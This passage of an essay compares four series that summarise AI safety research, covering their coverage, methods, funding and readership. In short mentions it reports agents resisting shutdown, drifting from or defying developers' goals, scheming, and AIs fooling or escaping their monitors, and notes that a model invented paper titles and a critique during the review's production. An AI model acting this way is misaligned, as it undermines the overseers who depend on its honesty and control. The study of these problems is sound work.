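By a rough calculation, Shah and Larks together would have missed more than 100 of the 400 articles, even if they had never covered the same work. At his final pace, Shah was publishing about 22 issues a year. If each had contained eight summaries, as #94 did, he would have covered about 175 works a year, but his later issues usually had fewer. The bibliography of Larks's last review listed a little over 110. The two did overlap, so they would have missed many more.

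I think growth caused most of the difficulty of keeping up, while the lapses cost readers particular things that nobody else supplied. Apart and Dotiwalla gave readers news, which was always the easiest part to replace. None of the stopgaps or digests compared budgets and reserves as Larks had, and few gave independent opinions like those Shah wrote under each summary. A donor in 2022 had more reason to miss Larks than a researcher had to miss Shah, because the researcher could at least read the papers.

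All of this evidence is anecdotal. A better test would be to sample ideas from Shah's spreadsheet, look for later posts that reinvent them, and compare how often this happened before and after July 2022. This would be slow, and the results would need adjusting for the number of people in the field, since more researchers produce more accidental repetition.

### What is left of the archives

In September 2026, LessWrong still hosted issue #172, with Shah's link to the spreadsheet at the top. The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which includes Robert Miles's reading of the last issue, was still on Apple's podcast service in February 2026. Larks's reviews remain on the EA Forum.

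People have continued to use this material, although the clearest examples come from around the time the two series ended. A dataset published in June 2022 includes 420 summaries from a popular alignment newsletter, almost certainly Shah's. They are a small part of the dataset, which also includes 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. Nanda referred his readers to several issues of the newsletter, and Larsen and Lifland listed Larks's reviews.

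The archives are bound to become less useful for current work. Shah's summaries end four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they omit much of what Dotiwalla and Gasteiger cover, such as whether models notice they are being tested. They are still a good place to look up older ideas that researchers discussed mainly on the forums.

A newcomer may not realise how old the archive is, because the forums' descriptions of the newsletter are out of date too. As of October 2025, nobody had edited LessWrong's description of its *Newsletters* tag since September 2020. Adding the date of the last issue there would keep people from subscribing and waiting for new ones.

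## The shallow reviews of technical AI safety since 2023

Gavin Leech started the shallow reviews because he thought nobody had an overview of the field. He argued that people can't allocate money and researchers well if they don't know where both are going now. He thought the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that it kept losing track of what it had learned. Researchers renamed ideas or abandoned projects, and newcomers couldn't find out why. The active research agendas had changed completely in the five years since Leech entered the field.

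In November 2023 Leech and a co-author who posts as Stag published a long index of current work. He called it unreadably long and expected people to search it, for instance to find out what had become of an idea they'd heard about at a conference, or roughly how many people were working on a problem. He told most readers to read his editorial and skim the section on their own field.

Leech said that directing donations wasn't his main aim, but he suggested a few places to give, including the LTFF, because specialists there would choose the grants. By 2021 Larks was also leaving the choice to the LTFF.

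Leech first planned to cover only technical alignment. He widened the scope to technical safety after people pointed out that his plan would exclude most of the work, including evaluations, which test what models can do. He included work he had heard of that at least one person had recently been doing. He left out governance, which he thought got enough attention, and did not search for academics who don't call their work alignment.

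### From organisations to agendas

Leech wrote an entry for each research agenda, whereas Larks wrote one for each organisation and Shah wrote one for each paper. A typical 2023 entry has a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change" (the argument for why the work would make AI safer). It also includes the names of some of the people involved, an estimate of how many work on it full-time, and links to the year's outputs and to critiques.

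An agenda entry brings together work from several organisations. Research on control, for example, studies how developers could get useful work out of AI systems that might be trying to subvert safety measures. In 2023 it appeared as a project of Redwood Research. By 2025 the control entry named five organisations (Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), whose work Larks would have had to cover in separate entries.

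The drawback is that agendas are hard to define. The reviewers group work together if it has similar methods or aims, or if the same people lead it. Anthropic's effort to reverse-engineer neural networks is a clear case. The least clear is what the reviewers call iterative alignment, in which companies adjust a model by training it on its own outputs. It is the largest agenda in the review, but it has no leader, and Leech noted in 2023 that he hadn't seen any of the companies state the argument for it. He wrote one himself, which assumes, among other things, that dangerous abilities are harder to develop than alignment. The people doing the work might not accept his argument.

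Agendas also vary enormously in size. In 2023 one entry covered a single researcher with $86,000, and another covered about 1,000 people.

Leech gave companies with many projects their own section because they didn't fit a list of topics. The 2025 review moved the companies to the top and compared five of them in a table. The five companies' safety teams ranged from under 1% to under 5% of staff, and their average scores from three outside safety ratings ranged from 17% to 51%.

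### How the team made the 2025 edition

The third review, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The team describes its method in enough detail to reconstruct the main steps:

1. They collected links during the year and again when the project began. They took arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts about AI. They also used Twitter, conference pages, and the links in digests by Gasteiger and three other writers.
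2. They drafted a list of agendas from the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the first papers they had found.
3. Once they had about 300 links, they wrote software to fetch more. A language model extracted details from the pages, filtered out irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the others.
4. The model missed things systematically, so the team went through the filtered links by hand and reclassified them.
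5. They divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent about two hours on each, merging and splitting agendas as they went.
6. They searched for critiques with LessWrong's list of incoming links, Google Scholar and other tools.
7. Ten friends reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. The team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew about.

The team included "steerability" because some academics use it instead of "alignment". They also had to remove papers on sequence alignment, an unrelated topic that turned up because it shares the word.

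The search sounds more thorough in the introduction, where they say they processed a year's worth of Twitter, than in the methods section, where they call this part of the search ad hoc. They also give the size of the raw collection as more than 2,000 links in one place and 3,300 in another. About 700 of these links made it into the review, so they kept roughly a fifth to a third.

The team say they gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. They also tried having a model reorganise the agendas to fit the papers, but the results weren't good. They checked by hand only the links the model had kept, so they couldn't recover a paper it had wrongly thrown out. They reduced this risk by telling the model to filter conservatively.

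Unlike Larks and Shah, the team published their code and candidate links, so readers can check whether the team rejected a missing paper or never saw it.

### What "shallow" means

Arb Research calls the reviews "shallow" because the reviewers aren't specialists in most of what they cover and spend little time on each entry. At two hours each, 70 agendas take about 140 hours. The reviewers print the number of outputs beside each agenda and most of the companies, and these numbers add up to 826. Even if the reviewers had spent all 140 hours on the outputs, they would have had about ten minutes for each. The entry on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see what they do, lists 57 outputs, which leaves about two minutes each, enough to find out what a paper is about but not whether it is right.

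In 2023 Leech wrote that nobody, including him and Stag, had read all of the material, and that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

The reviewers mostly leave judgement to other people. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), they wrote that they didn't comment on quality, and linked to one researcher's choice of the year's best work. They list critiques of each agenda where they can find them, though they say technical critiques are rare and they have probably missed many. In 2023 one group criticized its own theory of change as not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI.

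Leech gave his opinions on the whole field in his editorials. In 2023 he thought, with low confidence, that research on reverse-engineering models probably had enough people. He also thought the big companies were relying on AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, which would work only if there were no sudden leaps in ability. By 2025 his editorial had grown to about 6,000 words, and he published it separately.

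### One entry: weak-to-strong generalisation

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. This should work less well once the questions are too hard for people to judge the answers. In the agenda called weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers study this problem in advance by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

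*Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry on the review's website, gives its theory of change in three steps. Researchers first find techniques that supervise stronger models better than RLHF does. They then check whether these techniques fail as models become more capable. Finally, they use the techniques to keep the stronger systems aligned, and measure where the supervision breaks down. The 2024 entry had only the first two steps. The third step is what would make a powerful system safer, and it depends on results from today's models still holding for much more capable ones.

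The reviewers classify the agenda as engineering, which they define as "iterating over outputs", and give its target case as "average". Target cases, a scheme from Richard Ngo, are meant to show how difficult alignment would have to be for an agenda to be useful. The methods section defines only optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases, not average. The 2024 edition called the same agenda optimistic, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers changed their minds about it or only changed the label.

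The estimated staff is 2 to 20 people, down from 10 to 50 in 2024. The ranges overlap, so the agenda may not have shrunk. The 2024 entry named Shah and two other researchers whom the 2025 edition names under Google DeepMind instead, so some of the difference may come from where the reviewers listed people.

The entry lists four papers on how oversight changes with scale, whether models are too alike to supervise each other, whether debate between models helps, and the limits of the method. It gives their titles and authors but not their findings. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests a serious objection to the whole agenda, since a supervisor that thinks like the model it supervises will probably make the same mistakes. But the entry has no critiques section, although the 2024 entry linked to a critique by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist.

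A fifth paper, *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities*, is missing from this entry because the reviewers put it under another agenda, about using existing models to align later ones. They listed the paper on debate under both agendas. Someone who read only this entry would miss a paper with this agenda's name in its title, though a search of the whole post would find it.

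### Mapping agendas to "orthodox" problems

Since 2024 the reviewers have also guessed which of 13 "orthodox" problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. David "davidad" Dalrymple published the list in August 2023. It reflects one view of the field, in which the main worry is a superintelligent system that people can't reliably instruct, supervise or correct. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the website, shows how many agendas the reviewers matched to each problem.

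| Problem | Meaning | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise | Goals learned in training lead to unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | It could deceive or manipulate the people overseeing it | 26 |
| Value is fragile | Small errors in specifying human values could be catastrophic | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It could exploit flaws in the programs monitoring it | 13 |
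| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different final goals will all seek things like survival and resources | 8 |
| A boxed AGI might escape | A confined system could get out through hidden messages or by tricking people | 8 |
| Corrigibility is anti-natural | A system with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or changes | 6 |
| Fair, sane pivotal processes | The transition to powerful AI should be fair and shouldn't concentrate power | 4 |
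| No value handshake | People may be unable to negotiate meaningfully with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | Humans can do harm too | 3 |
| Someone else deploys first | Competition may lead developers to release unsafe systems | 3 |
| Pivotal processes need dangerous capabilities | Preventing a catastrophe with AI may require a dangerous AI | 1 |
| Pivotal processes need incomprehensible plans | People may be unable to check a plan that would work | 0 |

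A pivotal process is a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. The top three problems have 79 of the 128 matches, so by the reviewers' guesses, most agendas target a few difficulties. But the table doesn't measure staffing or progress, and a one-person agenda counts as much as one with hundreds of researchers. In 2024 the reviewers didn't match iterative alignment to any of the problems because they thought it implicitly questioned the list.

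The low numbers at the bottom also partly reflect the selection rule, which leaves out policy and strategy. Competition between developers and the concentration of power are largely political problems. A commenter on the 2024 edition said their work directly targeted two of these problems but wasn't really technical AI safety.

The matches can change a lot from year to year. In 2024 the reviewers matched activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals, to five problems. In 2025 they matched it to one, although they described the work in much the same way. Dalrymple's own approach, which uses mathematical proofs to guarantee that an AI's actions are safe, matched five problems in both years, which isn't surprising, since he published the list together with his plans for solving them.

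### The three editions compared

technicalities, as Leech calls himself on LessWrong, posted the second edition on 29 December 2024 with Stag and three new co-authors. He had ended the first one with "See you in 5 years", so this was about four years early.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Leech and Stag | Leech, Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordine and David Mathers | A team at Arb Research |
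| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Time per entry | No figure | About 1 hour | About 2 hours |
| Main headings | Understand, control, make AI solve it, theory | The same, plus safety by design | Black-box, white-box and others, with evaluations separate |
| Money | Resources of each project or organisation | Publicly announced funding | No totals |
| Form | Post and appendices | Post and spreadsheet | Post, spreadsheet, website, code and data |

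The 2023 edition has 55 entries with summaries and the 2025 edition has about 70, so the number of links per entry grew much faster than the number of entries. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links in 2024 would have become about 360 in 2025. Most of the jump to 800 must have come from the reviewers searching harder, so the link counts are a poor guide to how fast the field grows.

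Part of the increase came from counting the same work more than once. Anthropic's study of AI agents acting as insider threats appears in the company's own list and twice under red-teaming, perhaps because one link goes to a paper and another to a post.

The 2025 edition has new sections on training data, multi-agent systems, and the written rules that companies train models to follow. It also has an entry on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave generally. The reviewers called this a new agenda, with 17 outputs already. Evaluations had grown so much that they got their own main heading. *Evals* (2025) has 12 agendas and 183 papers on the website, more than a fifth of all the outputs listed.

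Several entries in the 2023 review have no heading in the 2025 review. They include shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of competing influences, and cyborgism, which trains researchers to work closely with language models. The reviewers said they had made the agendas "less charisma-based" and more about types of solution, so a missing heading doesn't mean the researchers stopped working. Alex Turner, for example, was one of the two researchers named under shard theory and appears under several other headings in 2025.

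The reviews also became less useful to donors, and they did not replace Larks's reserves table. In 2023 Leech listed each agenda's resources, but often had only the budget of a whole organisation. For example, he gave Redwood's $5.3m under two agendas. In 2024 the reviewers hoped to show funders what had already received money, but they said this was proving hard, and many entries had no figure. In 2025 they still named the funders but stopped collecting public funding figures.

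Leech wrote the first review without funding, though he had applied to the LTFF for a grant. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition. It also funds much of the work the review covers, and the red-teaming entry lists the funder's description of the research it wants to fund as one of the year's outputs. Larks's worry about the independence of the foundation's possible critics now applied to Arb too.

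The reviewers also have ties to the researchers they review. Leech disclosed that he often worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems group and had worked with the shard theory team. The 2025 edition appears on the LessWrong author page of Tomáš Gavenčiak, whom the 2023 edition named as a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group. These ties matter less than Larks's did, because the reviewers don't rank anyone or recommend grants.

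### Dead and dormant agendas

Leech complained in 2023 that nobody kept track of what researchers had abandoned and why. The 2025 edition ends with two lists for this purpose. The first covers organisations and agendas that were still active but had no public safety research that year that the team knew of, including Workshop Labs and Coordinal Research. The second, called the Graveyard, covers work known to be inactive, such as about half of the work at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. In most cases the team first asked the people involved whether it had missed anything, which was sensible because a group may be working in private.

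Comparing the editions shows that Conjecture's plan to build AI that imitates human reasoning faded. The company had about 20 people in 2022. Leech's 2023 entry on the plan tentatively put the staff at about 11. The 2024 estimate was 1 to 10, and the 2025 edition listed the agenda among those without public outputs. These estimates are rough and don't all count the same thing.

The reviews also recorded the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research. In 2023 Leech estimated that the team had 30 people and about $100m worth of computing power. By 2025 the reviewers could find no named successor.

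The Graveyard doesn't explain why the work ended, which was half of what Leech had wanted to know. In 2023, however, he linked to a small group's own account of what had happened to its research on whether an AI's abilities might suddenly outpace its alignment.

An agenda can also lose important supporters without being listed in the Graveyard. Sparse coding, which tries to break a model's internal signals into parts that people can understand, has 44 outputs in the 2025 edition, more than any other interpretability agenda. But the same edition's list of DeepMind's work includes a report that the method had given negative results on practical tasks and that the team was making it a lower priority, so the number of papers alone gives a misleading picture of sparse coding.

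### Corrections and criticism

A commenter told the reviewers not to write the 2024 edition because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed, but warned readers at the top that "activity is not the same as progress". They made the next edition much longer. The warning is right, but a reader who sees 57 papers on red-teaming may still be misled.

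The categories have been a problem in every edition. In 2023 Leech put each piece of work in one place but admitted that his categories overlapped, and activation engineering had two entries. In 2024 the reviewers noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and wondered whether a tree was the wrong structure. They kept the tree in 2025 but let people and papers appear in several places. This is better for browsing but makes the totals harder to interpret.

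The reviewers have been quick to accept corrections about staffing. In 2023 a researcher who uses causal models to understand AI agents told Leech that the equivalent of four to eight full-time staff worked on the topic, depending on how one counted doctoral students who worked on it part-time. Leech replied "excellent, thanks, will edit" and changed the entry. The next edition replaced the figure with a less informative range, 1 to 10.

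The staff estimates for iterative alignment are even harder to trust. They were about 1,000 in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024, and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. Companies are unlikely to have halved the staff doing this work while the field was growing, so the reviewers probably changed how they counted.

The 2023 edition covered Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts and whether AI could have something similar, but the 2024 edition left him out. He pointed this out in the comments, adding that the reviewers couldn't cover everything, and they restored his section. They estimated that he was the only person working on the agenda, and agendas with one researcher are the easiest to leave out because nobody else is likely to notice.

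The most serious complaint was about the 2025 entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. A commenter who described the research as "our work" said all three papers listed had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a web address that looked like a language model's placeholder. The commenter listed three real papers and wondered how many other sections had the same problem.

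Another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing. One author replied that the team had written the review entirely themselves, and pointed to their account of how they had used language models. According to that account, a model had extracted details from the pages, which could explain the wrong titles. Extraction doesn't explain an invented critique, which a model would be more likely to produce if asked to fill in a missing part of an entry. Neither the team nor its outside reviewers caught the error before publication. The other entries may be fine, but readers should open a link before citing a title from the review.

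The lists of names also need careful reading. On the website, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers simple tools for finding problems such as hidden goals in models. Its list of people includes Neel Nanda, an obvious person to ask, but also Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers. The team wants to help readers find someone to talk to, and a student would probably be more likely to get a reply from Nanda than from the other two.

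There is no sign yet of a 2026 edition, but the first three all came out in late November or December. The reviewers expect the field to eventually become too big for them to list by hand, even with help from language models. When a reader offered to help present future editions, one of the reviewers replied that they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year, and would talk about it "once we've recovered".

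## How much each series covered and who used it

Larks, Shah and Hendrycks were all publishing in late 2021, so that year is the best one for comparing their coverage of the same work. The table shows how the three series covered eight works from the period of Larks's final edition. The issue numbers come from matching each work to the titles in Shah's list of issues.

| Work | Alignment Newsletter | Larks's 2021 review | ML Safety Newsletter |
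|---|---|---|---|
| *Consequences of Misaligned AI* | #131 | Under CHAI | Older than the series |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | #133 | Under GovAI | Older than the series |
| *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* | #136 | Under FHI | Older than the series |
| Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | #146 | Under CHAI | Older than the series |
| The MineRL BASALT competition | #155 | Under CHAI | Older than the series |
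| Finite factored sets | #163 | Under MIRI | Older than the series |
| TruthfulQA | #165 | Under FHI | #1, under monitoring |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | #167 | Under CHAI | Same four headings as #1 |

Larks reviewed all eight works in the table and Shah gave each one a headline, so the table can't show how often their coverage overlapped. A fairer test is to compare everything Larks reviewed from FHI, GovAI and CHAI with Shah's headlines. At least seven of Larks's 27 short reviews of work from these organisations match a headline: four of the twelve from CHAI, two of the seven from FHI and one of the eight from GovAI. The true overlap was larger, because Shah usually summarised several works in an issue and named only one in the headline.

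The low figure for GovAI makes sense for a newsletter aimed at technical researchers. Larks reviewed GovAI papers on the failed 1946 plan for international control of nuclear weapons, the US government's legal powers over AI, and China's role in setting technical standards. None of these papers appeared in Shah's headlines.

The last column is mostly empty because six of the eight works came out well before the ML Safety Newsletter started, and Hendrycks mainly reported new papers. He would probably have skipped finite factored sets and Critch's essay anyway, since neither reports an experiment.

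### Different accounts of the same work

TruthfulQA is the only work in the table that all three writers are known to have summarised. Larks explained that language models copy human writing, so the better they copy, the more often they repeat common misconceptions when asked about them. He put "lie" in quotation marks and tagged the paper #Other. Shah's headline was "When large models are more likely to lie", which might have led someone who read no further to think the models were deceiving people on purpose. Hendrycks filed the paper under monitoring. A reader looking for work on honesty would have had to guess a different label in each series.

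Larks also explained a formal result in a few lines. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a person who cares about N attributes of the world and an AI system whose goal includes only M of them, where M is smaller than N. Suppose someone wants a car to be fast, cheap, comfortable and safe, but tells the system only about speed and price. Because resources are limited, anything the system uses for comfort or safety leaves less for speed and price, so it will sacrifice comfort and safety.

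Larks added the objection that two possible remedies, limiting the system's side effects and having the person keep updating its goal, both require somebody to know which attributes are missing.

Larks and Shah seem to have rated Critch's essay differently. Shah's headline introduced "plausible stories" of how humanity might fail to avert a catastrophe, while Larks doubted that the economics worked. The strongest version of the argument Larks could come up with was that AI-run firms would exploit insecure property rights. He suggested, not very seriously, that the solution to alignment might then be carbon taxes.

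Shah and Hendrycks each featured their own work prominently. Shah helped to organise BASALT, a competition to train agents for tasks like building a waterfall in Minecraft. People can recognise a nice-looking waterfall but can't formally define one, so the agents have to learn from human feedback. Hendrycks arranged his first issue under the four headings of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which he had co-written. Larks, who had no part in that paper, was less enthusiastic and called it basically an updated version of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an earlier list by some of the same people.

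### The 2025 newsletter and the 2025 review

The ML Safety Newsletter and the shallow reviews overlap in 2025, when the newsletter published at least four issues. Issues #15 and #16 together cover eight works. The table gives the closest match for each work in the third shallow review, using the Arb Research headings for evaluations and the review's section on training data.

| Work | Issue | Closest part of the 2025 review | Fit |
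|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown resistance | #15 | Other evals | Clear |
| Critique of scheming research | #15 | AI scheming evals | As a critique |
| OS-Harm | #15 | Various redteams | Partial |
| Goal drift | #15 | Other evals | Unclear |
| Prophet Arena | #16 | Capability evals | Unclear |
| O'Brien and colleagues on filtering | #16 | Training data | Clear |
| Anthropic on filtering | #16 | Training data | Clear |
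| Agent Red-Teaming | #16 | Various redteams | Clear |

Four of the eight papers fairly clearly belong in the review, and a fifth belongs there as a critique. Judging by fit is a weaker test than looking up each title in the review's spreadsheet, because the reviewers may have missed a paper that fits one of their headings. Two issues are also a small sample.

Doubtful cases such as OS-Harm are more informative. OS-Harm tests AI agents that use a computer for jobs such as coding and managing email. It changes ordinary tasks so that the user asks for something harmful, a document contains hostile instructions, or the agent has a chance to pursue a goal nobody gave it. It scores each agent on whether it finished the task and whether it did harm, since an agent too weak to do anything would otherwise look safe. Arb leaves security and misuse out of its definition of AI safety, so strictly only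 the part about the agent's own goals counts.

In the goal-drift study, agents managed investments in a simulated stock market. Some were told to make money and later told to invest in environmentally friendly companies, but they only partly switched. Others went against their developers' instructions under pressure from shareholders. None of Arb's evaluation headings mentions goal drift. It might go under scheming, but an agent that sticks to an old instruction isn't necessarily hiding anything.

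The newsletter included Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark, on the grounds that good forecasts could help people avert disasters. The same reasoning would justify including much ordinary AI research.

The leads of two other issues have the same problem. According to Reletter, #14 opened with a Google DeepMind defence against attacks hidden in the material an agent reads, which is security work. Issue #17 opened with new measures of general ability. The best systems scored 57% on tests of general intelligence and completed 2.5% of remote freelance-type jobs. Arb lists five papers under a heading for such measures.

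If every 2025 issue covered about four works, four issues would have covered about 16, or 2% of the roughly 800 links in the review. The newsletter is a poor index to the year's research, but it explains what the researchers did and found, which the review usually doesn't.

### Choosing a total

The share of alignment research that a series covered depends on how much was published as well as how much the series included. Larks's 2021 bibliography lists about a quarter as many items as Jan Kirchner and colleagues, who trained the classifier for alignment papers, counted for 2022. But the two counts are for different years, and many of Larks's entries are about governance, which a count of alignment articles would probably leave out.

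Later totals differ even more. The rate that The Guardrail's writers reported for early 2026 amounts to about 46,000 AI safety papers a year, and the third shallow review covered less than 2% of that number. It covered between a fifth and a third of the links that Arb's own team had collected, a larger share because Arb's search was much narrower.

For earlier years, the natural total to measure coverage against would be the bibliographic database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published in 2020. It appeared too early to help with most of the works above, but someone could use it to check the coverage of Larks's first few editions and the first two and a half years of Shah's newsletter.

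A narrower definition of safety work can raise a series' measured coverage. Of Larks's 27 reviews of work from FHI, GovAI and CHAI, about nine cover work that Arb's rule would exclude. They include seven from GovAI, a set of recommendations to the British government, and a paper on whether the universe can contain an infinite amount of value. Shah's headlines match seven of the 27 (26%), or seven of 18 (39%) if those nine are excluded.

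A single coverage figure for any of these series would therefore mislead, because readers need particular kinds of work. For a donor interested in governance or a student of agent foundations, the share of relevant work that a series covers would be quite different from its overall share.

### The 2022 survey of readers

The best evidence about readers comes from a survey that Shah advertised in Alignment Newsletter #172. He said an outside collaborator was running it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he didn't name the collaborator, and the LessWrong announcement, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), was also anonymous. The collaborator was the host of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, who stayed anonymous to avoid influencing the podcast's ratings.

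Respondents chose from a list of 24 resources, including books, courses, talks and three of the four series (the shallow reviews didn't exist yet). They rated the usefulness of each resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and said how likely they were to recommend it, on a scale where 3 meant a 60% to 80% chance. Of 139 people who described themselves, 99 left usable ratings. Some of the other 40 were lost to a fault that spoiled the answers of anyone who went back and changed a rating.

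The survey's published results include average ratings and "total usefulness", the average multiplied by the number of people who rated the resource. They give figures only for the highest-scoring resources on each measure, so some cells in the table are upper limits.

| Measure | Alignment Newsletter | ML Safety Newsletter | Larks's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usefulness, all respondents | 117 (fifth) | 85 or less | 85 or less |
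| Average, people working on technical alignment problems | 2.6 | 2.7 | Not among the leaders |
| Average, people paid for technical alignment research | 3.2 (second) | 2.5 or less | Not among the leaders |
| Paid researchers' likelihood of recommending it to peers | 3.0 | 3.0 | Not among the leaders |

From these figures, we can roughly estimate that at least 46 of the 99 respondents had spent more than half an hour on Shah's newsletter, since its total was 117 and its average among all respondents was at most 2.5. Only the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, talks by alignment researchers and Robert Miles's videos had higher totals. Among people trying to move into alignment, the newsletter came second, behind the podcast.

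The newsletter did less well among the specialists for whom Shah wrote. The paid researchers who used it liked it very much, but at most about six of them could have rated it, while at least ten rated talks. Two or three more answers could easily change an average from six people. Still, the pattern fits Shah's 2019 finding that most of his subscribers seemed to be outside the field.

People working on technical problems rated the two newsletters about equally useful, and the difference of 0.1 is well within the margin of error. But more of them read Shah's. About 16 rated it, compared with at most 11 for the ML Safety Newsletter, which was then less than a year old. Paid researchers were equally willing to recommend either newsletter to each other. Neither was among their leading recommendations for newcomers, which included an introductory course and Miles's videos.

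Larks's poor survey result is weak evidence of how well he served donors. The survey asked people interested in alignment research how useful they found each resource, and a donor who consulted one entry before giving might not have spent 30 minutes on it.

The sample was biased towards Shah's readers, because he had asked them to take part. They were also rating a newsletter that had barely appeared for months. The survey's author hoped the results would point people to good resources, but later doubted they had much effect. The only link to the results that the author had found was from an LTFF grant reviewer, who reported not paying much attention to the survey when deciding whether to fund AXRP.

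### Other evidence of use

Some of the clearest users of these series were other people who summarised research. Shah mentioned the end-of-year charity comparison in the title of newsletter #78 and "reviews of the field" in the title of #130.

Shah's summaries also became data for building AI tools. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* came from a team that wanted to build such tools for alignment researchers before more powerful models arrived. The team released a dataset for this purpose, apparently the one that includes the newsletter's summaries. Short summaries paired with papers are useful for training a model to summarise.

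No one seems to have counted how often papers or university courses cite any of the four series. Such a count would probably miss most of their use, because a researcher who finds a paper through a newsletter normally cites only the paper.

### The four series compared

| | Larks's reviews | Alignment Newsletter | ML Safety Newsletter | Shallow reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Work relevant to choosing a safety charity | What Shah thought alignment researchers should learn | Mainly experiments of interest to machine-learning researchers | Active technical agendas |
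| Labour | One person, around a job | One main writer, about 15 hours an issue, with helpers | Hendrycks, later with Blair | Two people in 2023, a team by 2025 |
| Funding | None mentioned | Pay for helpers from 2019 | Center for AI Safety | None in 2023, Coefficient Giving in 2025 |
| Archive | Forum posts with topic tags | Spreadsheet, forum posts and podcast | Newsletter site and some forum posts | Spreadsheet, website, code and data |
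| Independent opinions | On most works | On most works | Few | Mostly in separate editorials |
| Outcome | Stopped after 5 years | Stopped after 4 years and 3 months | Still publishing in 2026 | Three editions in 2 years |

The dated issues of the ML Safety Newsletter end with #19, but it continued to at least #21, which includes research on reducing political manipulation by AI models. The closing notes of #21 describe the Center for AI Safety's paper on AI deterrence as new. The Center discussed what seems to be the same paper in its general newsletter in June, so #21 probably came out around then or later. The ML Safety Newsletter therefore published at least four issues in 2026, twice as many as the dated record shows, and there is no longer evidence that it lapsed after March.

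Both surviving series have organisational backing and have added writers, while Larks worked alone throughout and Shah was nearly alone again by 2021.

Money is a less convincing explanation for why some series lasted. Leech produced the first shallow review without a grant, and a second edition followed a year later. Most of Shah's contributors drifted away even though he could offer to pay them. His series also ended despite having the best archive of its time, a spreadsheet. Larks published only once a year and still ran short of time.

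The series' different ages make them harder to compare. The shallow reviews are only about three years old, and Larks and Shah were both still publishing after three years. The ML Safety Newsletter is a better comparison because it has lasted longer than Shah's newsletter.

Wanting a series to last may also lead people to set up an organisation, so the organisation may not be why the series lasts. Shah had a team but chose not to replace the people who left.

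A series' survival may depend as much on how much opinion it contains as on whether an organisation runs it. Larks and Shah judged most of what they covered, and their series ended when they stopped writing. The surviving series mostly describe research, and that job is easier to hand to somebody else. Four cases can't separate the two explanations, because the series with the most opinions also depended on a single person. Shah's newsletter came closest to a test in late 2019, when team members were signing their own opinions, but the team didn't last long enough to settle the question.
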